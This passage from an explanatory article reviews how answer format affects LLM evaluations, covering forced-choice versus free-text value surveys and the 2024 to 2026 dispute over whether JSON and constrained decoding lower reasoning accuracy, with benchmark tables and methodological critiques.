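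The changes shifted both models in the same political direction. On economics, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's were towards the right, and on social questions 84.6% and 69.2% were towards the libertarian end. The models may simply have agreed less often when they wrote at length, whatever the subject, since every majority that reversed went from agreement to disagreement. That habit could produce both shifts, because rejecting "Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" presumably moves a model to the right, and rejecting "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children" moves it towards the libertarian end. The test can't separate such a habit from a political view, because it converts each answer directly into a position.

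The experiment also changed more than the answer format. The multiple-choice prompts asked for the model's opinion, while the open-ended ones put it in a scene, usually one where a human would be speaking. A model may well argue differently as a podcast guest than in its ordinary role as an assistant, so we can't attribute all the reversals to the format.

### Whether the forced answer matters to users

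Röttger and colleagues' main argument concerns ecological validity, or how well a test reflects real use. Researchers test models for political values because millions of people use them, and a slanted model might influence what those people think. But users rarely ask a model to pick a level of agreement from a list, and most of the tested models did not pick one unless forced. The forced answers may therefore not reflect any behaviour that users encounter. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, that side is poor evidence of the model's own values.

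An unrealistic test can still be useful if its results predict realistic behaviour. An eye chart, for example, predicts well whether someone can read a road sign. The forced questionnaire would be useful in the same way if a model that ticks "agree" also tended to write essays in favour. The experiment with written opinions tested this directly for two models, and on about a third of the statements the forced answer was the opposite of the written opinion.

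The written opinions also differ somewhat from what users see. Someone who asks a chatbot about taxes probably doesn't tell it to take a clear stance, and would often get the balanced reply that the models gave in the first experiment. Answers were still unstable in this more realistic format. Across the ten open-ended prompts, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues accept this, and conclude that evaluators should make local claims about a model in a particular use rather than global claims about its values. On that view, an evaluator could report that a model argues against rent control when asked for a blog post, but not that it is a right-wing libertarian.

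### Cost and consistency

Researchers who keep the forced format have practical reasons. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's answers to the Political Compass Test change when the prompt gives it a persona, a short description of an invented person. They used 200,000 personas and seven models, so one pass through the test's 62 statements produced 86.8 million answers. Further passes, with the personas explicitly labelled left-libertarian or right-authoritarian, brought the total above 260 million. Written opinions would have needed far more text per answer, which they call computationally impractical.

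The cost is a good reason not to collect 260 million essays, but a few thousand would show whether the two formats agree. Bernardelle and colleagues themselves cite IssueBench, a 2026 project led by Röttger that measures political bias at scale using realistic requests for writing help.

They are less vulnerable than the earlier studies to error from the forced format, because they compare a model with itself under different personas. If the format always moved a model's score two points to the left, the error would cancel out of every comparison. But it would not cancel if a persona changed how readily the model agrees with statements in general. A persona that made the model more agreeable would then appear to shift its ideology, in a direction that depended on how the test's statements were worded.

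Bernardelle and colleagues also cite Rozado's 2024 study, which found that models' political leanings keep the same direction across different questionnaires. This is useful evidence against one badly written test having produced the result, but it does little to answer the objection about format, because questionnaires that all force a choice can share the same error. If a model tends to agree with whatever statement it sees, several tests with similarly worded statements will place it in the same corner of the map. The paraphrase experiment suggests that the broad direction is fairly robust within the forced format but the exact coordinates are not. More questionnaires of the same kind can't show how much of that direction persists in ordinary conversation.

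### One recommendation, in prose

Another reply to Röttger and colleagues is that realistic answers may contain too little to measure. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues ran into this problem in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (first released in February 2026). They studied what advice models give in social situations, such as whether the models encourage people to act on impulse. They took statements from psychological questionnaires and turned each one into several short requests for advice, each with two opposed courses of action. In one request, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human raters who saw it preferred to wait, while xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking at once.

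The models answered in prose rather than with a letter, but the prompt required them to use no more than two sentences and recommend exactly one of the two actions. This combines free text with a forced choice, much as the prompts for written opinions did. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then matched each reply to one of the actions or to neither. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own on all 100 replies they checked.

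Taubenfeld and colleagues explain that early trials without these limits failed because the models tended to write long, generic lists, and most of them often replied that both options were possible. The 25 models in the study include Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the tendency to hedge has persisted in models released since 2023. The researchers also found that models that give a non-committal reply often have an inclination that a user could bring out by insisting. They see their prompt as a stand-in for such a user. This gives the forced choice some ecological validity, since people do tell chatbots to stop hedging and say which option is better, though presumably less often than they ask for advice.

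Even under these instructions, the judge couldn't identify the recommended action in 4% of replies, or roughly 45,000 of the about 1.1 million collected (20 from each model for each of 2,262 scenarios). The researchers excluded these and still had at least ten usable replies for 99% of the scenarios. But the excluded replies probably come disproportionately from the dilemmas where a model is least likely to choose an action, and correcting the judge's classification errors would not reveal what the model would have recommended there.

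The forced choice also affects how to read the main result. In scenarios where human raters split about evenly, a single model's replies still agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and Taubenfeld and colleagues warn that models could push millions of users towards the same side. Suppose that a model, when not instructed to choose, would tell 18 users out of 20 that either choice is reasonable and advise the other two to confront a colleague. When instructed to choose, it might advise all 20 to confront the colleague. The study would then record complete agreement, which accurately describes the advice given to users who insist on a recommendation but not what most users hear. The human raters could choose a neutral option, but they did so in only 7% of their ratings, and leaving those out did not change the main conclusions.

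The same data suggest that models' self-ratings on questionnaires are also poor predictors of their behaviour. When Taubenfeld and colleagues asked the models to rate their agreement with the underlying statements, all 25 placed themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet in scenarios on which people disagreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The questionnaire and the scenarios differ in content as well as format, so the discrepancy can't be attributed to format alone.

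### Whether forcing inflates or deflates a value

If forced choice distorted measured values in a known direction, evaluators could allow for it. In *GYROval*, a paper presenting a test of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and conclude that the direction is disputed. They cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues for the view that forced choice deflates values, Kabir and colleagues for the view that it inflates them, and Moore and colleagues for rough consistency between formats. The original studies conflict less than this summary suggests, because they measured different things.

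Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. The questions were about personal facts, such as sex, health insurance and whether the person had given birth in the past year. When each model's answers were averaged over different orders of the options, the models without instruction training gave every option almost the same probability, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more, but even GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an equal split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

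An even split after averaging may mean that a model has no preference, or that it always picks the same letter whatever the content. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found strong preferences for the letter A, especially in small models. They repeated the analysis on large opinion surveys and found that a model with nearly even answers will seem to represent whichever social group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

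These are serious problems for value surveys, and *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that research on value alignment still relies heavily on methods that score the option letters. But the main experiments had no free-text condition, so they can't show that forcing a choice made the answers more even. Scoring the option letters could equally be the cause, since the mismatch between letter scores and written answers is well established.

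In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared constrained and less constrained answers, using the World Values Survey and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. They report that models' answers matched human cultures more closely when the responses were not forced. Didenko and colleagues describe this as inflation, but it implies that forcing responses weakens the match, which is the same direction of effect that they attribute to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. A closer match also doesn't mean a stronger value, since a model that closely matched an evenly divided country would give evenly divided answers.

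Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) disagree more substantially with Röttger and colleagues in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They tested a range of models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They used the probabilities of the option letters for multiple-choice questions and had Llama 3 identify the stance of open-ended answers. They found the models relatively consistent between the two formats, and more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

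Several differences could explain why one team saw reversals on a third of the statements and the other saw consistency. The two comparisons of multiple-choice and open-ended answers had no model in common. Moore and colleagues included topics on which nearly everyone agrees, while the Political Compass Test consists largely of provocative statements. They also didn't count reversals, but averaged the distance between two sets of answer probabilities. On a question with two possible stances, a complete reversal scores about 0.46 on this measure. If a model reversed itself completely on a third of such questions and didn't change on the rest, its average would be about 0.15, which may look like a modest inconsistency. It is hard to say how far the findings conflict without applying both measures to the same models and questions.

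Free text has not performed best in every comparison, either. Didenko and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues gave the World Values Survey to ten models and found substantial biases towards particular options under every scoring method. They also report that scoring the probability of each option's full text was more robust than the other methods, including letting the model write freely.

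Didenko and colleagues keep a forced choice between two actions in their own test of 224 short scenarios, and defend it with a narrower claim than most value surveys make. They found that a model's score could shift by more than 20% of the scale with the topic, the language or the role the scenario gave it, but that the ranking of the 20 models stayed fairly stable. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is more secular may not need the absolute score. However, they did not vary the answer format, so the ranking might still change in free text. They also kept the two options in a fixed order. A word-based check could identify the action that raises the score in 141 scenarios, and in 129 of those it was the second option. A model that preferred second options would therefore score higher in every topic and language, and this alone would make its rank look stable.

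## The 2024 dispute over JSON and reasoning

Questions about values have no correct answers, so finding out which format makes a model answer worse requires problems with known solutions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such problems in *Let Me Speak Freely?* to test whether requiring a format harms reasoning. The paper came out in August, and a company that sells structured-output software published a rebuttal in November. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, but evaluators can still make the mistakes the dispute uncovered.

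Tam and colleagues compared four conditions. In the loosest, the model reasoned in prose and finished with a phrase such as "The final answer is". In another, the model wrote the same kind of reply, then converted it to JSON in a second pass. A stricter condition added a format instruction with a schema, which described the fields the output must contain, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting offered by OpenAI, Google and others that makes the model return valid JSON. Tam and colleagues assumed that providers implement it through constrained decoding.

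*Let Me Speak Freely?* tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on seven tasks. Three of the tasks needed several steps of reasoning. In GSM8K, the model solves school mathematics problems. In Last Letter, it joins the last letters of four names, and in Shuffled Objects, it works out who or what ends up where after a series of swaps. The other four were classification tasks. In DDXPlus, the model picks a diagnosis from 49 diseases, and in MultiFin, it sorts financial texts by subject. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in Task 280, it identifies which kind of stereotype a passage concerns.

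The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three models with complete results, in the order free text / JSON instruction / JSON mode. The free-text and JSON-instruction scores are averages over nine prompt wordings.

| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.3 / 89.2 / 47.8 | 76.6 / 49.3 / 29.9 | 74.7 / 48.9 / 65.4 |
| Last Letter | 65.4 / 77.0 / 0.7 | 56.7 / 25.2 / 1.8 | 70.1 / 28.0 / 7.6 |
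| DDXPlus | 41.6 / 60.3 / 84.9 | 44.1 / 55.5 / 51.9 | 12.0 / 23.4 / 22.6 |
| Sports Understanding | 79.9 / 78.9 / 77.8 | 67.2 / 80.0 / 76.8 | 69.5 / 73.4 / 72.1 |
| Task 280 | 68.6 / 70.3 / 67.2 | 72.7 / 70.6 / 78.1 | 65.3 / 39.5 / 74.6 |
| MultiFin | 63.5 / 65.2 / 66.8 | 63.0 / 64.0 / 66.0 | 60.3 / 57.7 / 54.8 |

JSON mode scored below free text in all six reasoning comparisons and above it in nine of twelve classification comparisons. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability and that stricter ones generally reduce it more, but their results were less uniform. Gemini gained almost 12 points on Last Letter when the prompt asked for JSON, and Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than under the looser instruction. On Shuffled Objects, four of the five models scored higher with the JSON instruction than in free text, though two only marginally.

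Most models scored almost the same in the two-pass condition as in free text, so producing JSON lowered their scores little if they could reason in prose first. Nguyen and colleagues later put both steps into one reply and applied the mask only after the reasoning.

JSON notation by itself also lowered accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.0% in prose and 74.7% when instructed only to reply in JSON. When the prompt also specified the two fields, it scored 49.3%. The two-field replies cost about a quarter less to generate than the prose replies, so GPT-3.5 probably wrote less reasoning when it had to put the reasoning in a field.

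Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped on the classification tasks by narrowing the possible answers. Some prompts for DDXPlus and MultiFin told the model not to answer "Insufficient information", which suggests that it sometimes gave that answer without the instruction. On a task with a known diagnosis, removing that answer raises the score.

### An answer field before the reasoning

The order of the JSON fields explains the lowest scores in the table. Tam and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5's JSON-mode replies to Last Letter and found that every one put the "answer" field before the "reason" field.

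Suppose a shop sells 15 cups in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon, and customers then return 6. The number that stay sold is 39. Two models might reply:

```
{"reasoning": "15 + 30 = 45, and 45 - 6 = 39.", "answer": 39}
{"answer": 24, "reasoning": "Twice 15 is 30, and 30 - 6 = 24."}
```

In the first reply, the model writes the calculation before it reaches the answer field, which makes 39 more likely. In the second, the model has to write a number straight after the field name. It writes 24, and the reasoning that follows is likely to justify 24. The same thing would happen in prose that began "24, because", so the JSON syntax has little to do with it.

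Whether a model gives its answer before or after its reasons changes the reasoning behind the decision, and an evaluator can easily miss this in a log of the replies. When the answer comes first, the evaluator still sees an answer with reasons, but the model wrote those reasons after committing to the answer.

Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, measured the effect directly by reversing the order of the reasoning and answer fields in the prompt. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, fell from 94.2% to 31.8% on GSM8K and from 90.0% to 2.7% on Last Letter. The larger GPT-4o fell from 95.8% to 53.8% on GSM8K. The loss was smaller on harder questions from LiveBench, another benchmark, where Castillo's *Structured outputs* (2024) reports 46.7% for GPT-4o with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first.

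An evaluator could make this mistake even after writing the fields in the right order. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), Dylan Castillo, a developer who reran much of the disputed work, says he put "reasoning" first in his schema, but Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically before Gemini generated anything, which put "answer" first. To check, he sent 100 random schemas, and all of them came back sorted. He then renamed "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet.

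With that change and some improvements to the prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on GSM8K and 81.3% on Last Letter under an enforced schema, compared with the 47.8% and 0.7% that Tam and colleagues had recorded. Both new scores are within two points of Castillo's free-text scores, so correcting the field order, with some help from the better prompts, removed almost all of the loss. Google announced better control over field order only in November 2025, in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Reasoning models that work through a problem before the JSON begins should be much less sensitive to field order.

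However, field order doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. The format instructions for the reasoning tasks put the reasoning first, and GPT-3.5 still lost 27 points on GSM8K under the JSON instruction.

### The objection to the parser

The company .txt, whose business is structured generation, published its rebuttal on 20 November 2024. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt argued that the original comparison was unfair in several ways. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but it published its code, so others could check the claims.

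One objection concerned Claude 3 Haiku, which Tam and colleagues used to extract the answers from free text and called a "perfect text parser". Kurt compared three ways of reading their saved Llama 3 replies to one version of the Last Letter prompt. A strict search pattern for "answer is" followed by four letters gave an accuracy of 35%. Claude's readings gave 57%, because Claude also recognised replies such as "The answer is AAA R". Kurt then wrote more flexible patterns, which gave 61%.

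This shows that the parser was imperfect, but it doesn't weaken the case against JSON. The model's replies are the same in all three readings, so the strict pattern gave a low score because it misclassified some of them. Correcting Claude's remaining errors would raise the free-text score and widen its lead over JSON.

The choice of parser can even determine which format scores higher. Tam and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's free-text answers on GSM8K scored 43.7% when parsed with a strict pattern and 75.5% when parsed by Claude. With the JSON instruction, the model scored 49.3%, so an evaluator using the strict pattern would have concluded that JSON helps.

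An earlier set of tests from the company has much the same problem. .txt's *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance* reported gains on GSM8K for all eight models tested. It extracted the unconstrained answers with a fixed pattern and used the same kind of pattern to constrain the others, so only the unconstrained answers could fail to match. Without constraints, one model scored 63.4% when the examples in the prompt were in ordinary text and 18.9% when they were in JSON. With constraints, it scored 71.1% on the JSON version. Constraints would be unlikely to restore a lost ability to do the mathematics so completely, so many of the missing answers had probably just failed to match the pattern.

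In Tam and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in prose and 23.4% with the JSON instruction, but 60% of its JSON outputs couldn't be parsed. If those outputs were as accurate as its prose answers, parsing failures alone account for about 52 of the 63 points it lost. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors are not the main cause of the differences between formats. This is true of GPT-3.5, whose JSON failed to parse only 0.13% of the time on the same task, but probably not of Claude. Scores improved when they had Claude repair the broken outputs in a second call.

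### The objection to the prompts

Kurt's most damaging objection was that the two arms received different instructions. The free-text prompt for Last Letter described the answer format. The prompt he found in the saved JSON-mode data for Llama 3 described the task and ended with only "You must use the tool". It didn't mention JSON, name the fields or explain what the tool was. A low score in that arm could mean that JSON harms reasoning, or that the prompt didn't make clear what the model should produce.

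He wrote a new prompt that described the two fields and included a worked example in JSON, then ran Llama 3 8B with and without constrained decoding.

| Task | Same prompt, unconstrained | Same prompt, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

On Last Letter, 77% is ten times the score that Tam and colleagues recorded for this model in JSON mode, so better prompting removed the collapse. Kurt also concluded that structured generation improves performance, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the difference between 73% and 77% is six questions, which could easily be chance.

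*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) later tested four constrained-decoding programs on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts. None scored below the unconstrained model on any of the three tasks, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. Constrained decoding therefore probably did no harm to small Llama models on these tasks.

But Tam and colleagues had tested more than the mask. Castillo noticed that in Kurt's GSM8K and Last Letter comparisons, the "unstructured" prompt also contained JSON examples and asked for JSON. Any loss in accuracy from writing JSON instead of prose would have affected both conditions, so the comparison couldn't detect it. Kurt also ran a prose version of Last Letter, which scored 66% without constraints and 68% with them. Those scores are lower than his JSON scores, but the prose prompt also had a different example and different instructions.

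Tam and colleagues replied on the discussion page of *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They pointed out that Kurt had based his free-text comparison on a prompt with one worked example, which had produced unusually poor answers. Kurt attributed the poor answers to the example using two names when the questions used four. Without the example, the same prompt had scored 78.0% in free text. This is effectively equal to the 77% for JSON, so it shows neither the advantage Kurt claimed for JSON nor the large loss reported in the original paper. Free text without an example averaged 70.1% over all nine prompts, but comparing that average with one carefully written JSON prompt would be unfair to free text.

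### Castillo's replication

Castillo's *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) tested whether the rebuttal held for another model. He first repeated Kurt's experiment on Llama 3 8B, after rewriting the prompts so that the model could give its unstructured answers in ordinary text. With three worked examples, structured answers scored 0.5 points lower on GSM8K, 4 points higher on Last Letter and about 1 point higher on Shuffled Objects, and he agreed with .txt about this model.

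He then tested GPT-4o mini, a model Tam and colleagues had added results for in a later version of their paper. By then OpenAI offered a setting that, unlike JSON mode, enforces a full schema. The table compares that setting with free text.

| Task | Experiment | Free text | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Tam and colleagues | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| | Castillo, no examples | 94.3% | 93.5% |
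| | Castillo, three examples | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Last Letter | Tam and colleagues | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| | Castillo, no examples | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | Castillo, three examples | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | Tam and colleagues | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| | Castillo, no examples | 95.1% | 89.8% |
| | Castillo, three examples | 92.7% | 65.9% |

On GSM8K, structured answers scored three points below free text, and better prompts reduced the gap to about one point. On Shuffled Objects, better prompts widened the gap from one point to five without examples and to 27 with them. JSON mode and function calling also did worse than free text there. Castillo kept adjusting the prompts but couldn't close the gap. He concluded that Tam and colleagues had not tested their claim properly, but that it might still hold for some tasks.

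Enforcing the schema lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on Shuffled Objects, but asking for JSON in the prompt did not consistently lower it. With the field order corrected, Gemini scored 97.2% in free text and 86.2% under an enforced schema. When the schema was only in the prompt, it scored 92.3% without examples and 98.4% with three, compared with 92.7% for free text with three. Every way of producing JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's score on this task, while none lowered Llama 3's. Castillo allowed up to three retries when GPT-4o mini's output was unreadable, which may have hidden some of JSON's practical drawbacks but can't have caused the model's lower scores.

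Correcting the prompts therefore removed the effect for one model, reduced it on some tasks and increased it on another. A mismatch between prompts is a confound, a second difference between the arms that could produce the result by itself. Removing a confound doesn't necessarily make the measured effect smaller.

### Matching the two arms

Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of "structured output". Tam and colleagues used the term for any required notation, while Kurt meant strict constrained decoding and objected to treating JSON mode as the same thing. Castillo points out that Gemini shows no overall loss under the broad definition but a clear loss on Shuffled Objects under the narrow one. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare prose with JSON, or JSON produced with constrained decoding to JSON produced without it. The next section covers the 2026 experiments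 that separate these causes.

The arms also need equally informative prompts, which may not be identical, because a JSON example helps a model that has to write JSON but may distract one that has to write prose. Castillo kept the task description constant and changed only the reply template, which had "ANSWER:" on its own line in one arm and an "answer" field in the other. Even then, adding three examples lowered GPT-4o mini's score on Shuffled Objects by 2 points in free text and by 24 with a schema. Testing only with the examples, or only without them, would have given a misleading estimate of the format effect.

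Tam and colleagues handled prompt wording more carefully than their critics. They used nine wordings and reported how much the scores varied, whereas Kurt's rerun used one prompt per condition and Castillo's used two. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the standard deviation across wordings was 2.8 points in free text and 12.0 with the JSON instruction. Either side could therefore have supported its case with real data by choosing the JSON wording that scored best or worst.

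A schema can also be more restrictive or longer than the task needs. In its earlier tests, .txt let models write up to 700 characters of reasoning, because limits of 300 and 500 had produced smaller gains or none. Kurt's constrained runs on Last Letter allowed 250 characters, enough to list four letters but too few for a longer argument. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini solved 51% of a set of hard mathematics problems in plain JSON mode and 34% with a 1,774-character schema in the prompt.

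Neither Kurt nor Castillo reran the classification tasks, because both accepted that structured output does better on them. In those tasks the model picks one item from a fixed list, which makes them the closest in the dispute to an evaluation of decisions. Gemini's rise from 41.6% to 84.9% on DDXPlus is as large as most of the losses the two sides argued about, and it came from the same experiment with the same mismatched prompts. The gain could reflect better diagnoses, fewer refusals to choose or fewer parsing errors, and the published scores don't show which.

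## The 2026 experiments that separate the instruction from the decoder

The 2024 dispute over JSON mixed the effect of the format instruction with the effect of constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues separated them in *The Format Tax* (April 2026). They gave models the same prompt, which included a format instruction, with and without constrained decoding, and also asked every question without a format instruction. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the free-text answers and the structured answers produced without constrained decoding, and the effect of constrained decoding is the difference between the two structured conditions. They didn't test constrained decoding without an instruction, because it makes models produce incoherent text when the prompt doesn't specify a format.

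### One prompt, with and without the mask

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four small commercial ones. Three of the four tasks had right answers: 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The fourth was open-ended writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The published schemas put a reasoning section before the answer, so the 2024 mistake of putting the answer first is unlikely to explain the results. Correct answers counted even when the reply broke the required format.

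The table gives accuracy in free text, then the change in percentage points, averaged over the three reasoning tasks and the available formats. No model used hidden reasoning in these runs.

| Model | Free text | Instruction only | Instruction and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
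| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues report an average loss of 3.9 points from the instruction and 1.6 from the mask, close to what the first six rows give (4.2 and 1.6). They also tested each of the 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and found a change too large to be chance in 39 of them. In 36 of those, the change appeared with the instruction alone, and in the other 3 it appeared only with the mask.

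Adding the mask raised the share of replies in the required format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Showing the model the grammar or worked examples didn't close the gap with free text either.

The mask had a larger effect in some cases than it did on average. With JSON, the format evaluators are most likely to use, the six open-weight models lost a mean of 6.6 points on MATH-500 with the instruction alone and 11.0 with the mask added. SmolLM3's loss rose from 11.9 points to 22.8. With LaTeX on the same problems, however, the mask reduced Nemotron's loss from 24.7 points to 4.2.

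### How many answers changed

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in free text, 24.1% became wrong with the instruction alone and 25.9% with the mask as well. A model that starts at 61.5% accuracy and loses 24.1% of its correct answers would drop by about 15 points if none of its wrong answers became right. The actual drop was about 4 points, so wrong answers on roughly 11% of all questions must have become right.

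These rates overstate the format effect. Each model answered each question once, with random sampling, so some answers would have changed even if Lee and colleagues had only repeated the free-text prompt. A second free-text run would have shown how many. Comparing 24.1% with 25.9% is still informative because chance affects both figures, and the small difference suggests that the mask adds little to the instruction. An evaluator studying decisions that have no right answer would need that second run, because the share of changed decisions is the main result.

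The changes seem to come from altered reasoning. Across about 110,000 pairs of replies, 71% of the structured replies were shorter than the free-text ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers were least likely to turn wrong when the two replies were about equally long. When the structured reply was much shorter or much longer, more than 40% of correct answers turned wrong. The pattern was the same with and without the mask. Length may be an effect of the errors as well as a cause, because faulty reasoning can also make a reply too short or too long.

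About a third of the original loss was a scoring error. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with a fixed program and measured an average loss of 10.1 points. The program handled answers inside markup poorly. For example, it rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the answer key was "3,5,7". When a judge model compared each answer with the key instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points.

On the writing task, asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of five models by about 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup before judging tested whether the judge model simply disliked LaTeX commands. It made little difference to the scores, which means the prose itself had become worse.

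### Newer closed models

Three of the four commercial models lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within about 3 points of its free-text score on every task and format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored up to 13.5 and 11.9 points higher on the logic puzzles when they answered in a structured format. Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles per model that the model had solved only in the structured format, and found that most of the free-text failures were real reasoning errors. The template seems to have led these models to work through the clues more carefully. An evaluator who wants to know what a model would normally do should still treat this gain as a format effect.

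GPT-5.4 nano was robust to the instruction but not to every mask. On MATH-500, the mask did no harm with JSON but lowered accuracy by 59.4 points with XML and 28.7 points with LaTeX. The replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field often held a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and the mask on, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on constrained JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars.

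Constrained decoding was available only for JSON on Claude and Grok, so nobody knows whether they share the problem. Four small models from three companies are also too few to represent closed models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The results show that a model can reason inside a format without losing accuracy, but an evaluator needs a free-text arm to check whether a particular model does.

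### A second pass or hidden reasoning

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating the two should reduce it. In Lee and colleagues' two-pass condition, the first call contained no mention of a format. Two-pass generation significantly improved accuracy over a single structured pass in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

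For some models, the two-pass score was higher than the free-text score. OLMo 3.1 32B gained about 8 points over free text on GPQA. Copying the first answers into a new form couldn't raise the score, so the second call must have recovered answers that the free-text scorer had missed or changed some answers. It could change answers because its prompt included the task again. A correction of this kind looks like an improvement on a science question, but in a study of decisions it would mean that the recorded choice came partly from the second call.

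The second pass can also introduce errors. When Qwen3 8B had to produce LaTeX from a grammar, with no examples, its two-pass accuracy on ZebraLogic was 36 points lower than with free text and slightly lower than with a single pass.

Hidden reasoning separates the two steps within one call. The model first writes out reasoning that the user doesn't see, and the format applies only to the visible reply. With hidden reasoning on in both arms, the average format effects for each open-weight model and task ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8, and most were close to zero. Words about formatting appeared in at most about 3% of the hidden sentences, which suggests that the models mostly worked on the problem before formatting the answer.

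Hidden reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of structured answers in 43 of 72 combinations, by 9.2 points on average, and lowered it in 11. These figures combine the recovery of accuracy lost to the format with the ordinary benefit of longer reasoning. Even in free text, hidden reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 93.7% and lowered OLMo 3 7B's on ZebraLogic from 69.3% to 51.7%. It did not recover the quality lost on the writing task, but two-pass generation helped there.

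Both methods address altered reasoning. Neither can restore an answer that the form excludes.

### Switching the mask on after the reasoning

A third method, which *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls In-Writing, keeps everything in one reply but delays constrained decoding. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as an opening brace or the marker that ends a reply. The software then turns on the constraint, and the model fills in a short JSON object. When the trigger is the end marker, the model has already finished its free-text answer, and the object adds only 10 to 20 tokens.

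The baseline for the method was the 2024 free-text scores, for which Claude 3 Haiku had extracted the answers. With the 2024 prompts, which didn't mention the JSON field, Llama 3 8B rose from 74.7% to 77.9% on GSM8K and from 27.0% to 39.0% on Shuffled Objects, but fell by one percentage point on Last Letter. The largest gain was on the diagnosis task, DDXPlus, where Gemma 2 9B rose from 22.9% to 50.1%.

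The DDXPlus result also helps explain why structured output did so much better on that task, which the 2024 dispute left open. Llama 3 had scored 12.0% there in free text, but when Nguyen and colleagues searched the saved logs, they found the correct diagnosis in 49.1% of the answers that Claude had extracted. The scorer required an exact match, and Claude had sometimes surrounded the diagnosis with extra words. Searching for the diagnosis anywhere in the text is more lenient than the test the JSON answers had to pass, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of Llama's poor free-text score came from the scorer marking correct answers wrong.

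The method can fail when its trigger is an opening brace. Small models sometimes wrote a brace in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then forced them to give a final answer before they had one. On GSM8K, Qwen3 1.7B scored 59.0% this way, compared with 73.8% when a larger model extracted its free-text answers. Using only the end marker as the trigger avoids this problem, and a limit on the length of the free part handles models that never stop.

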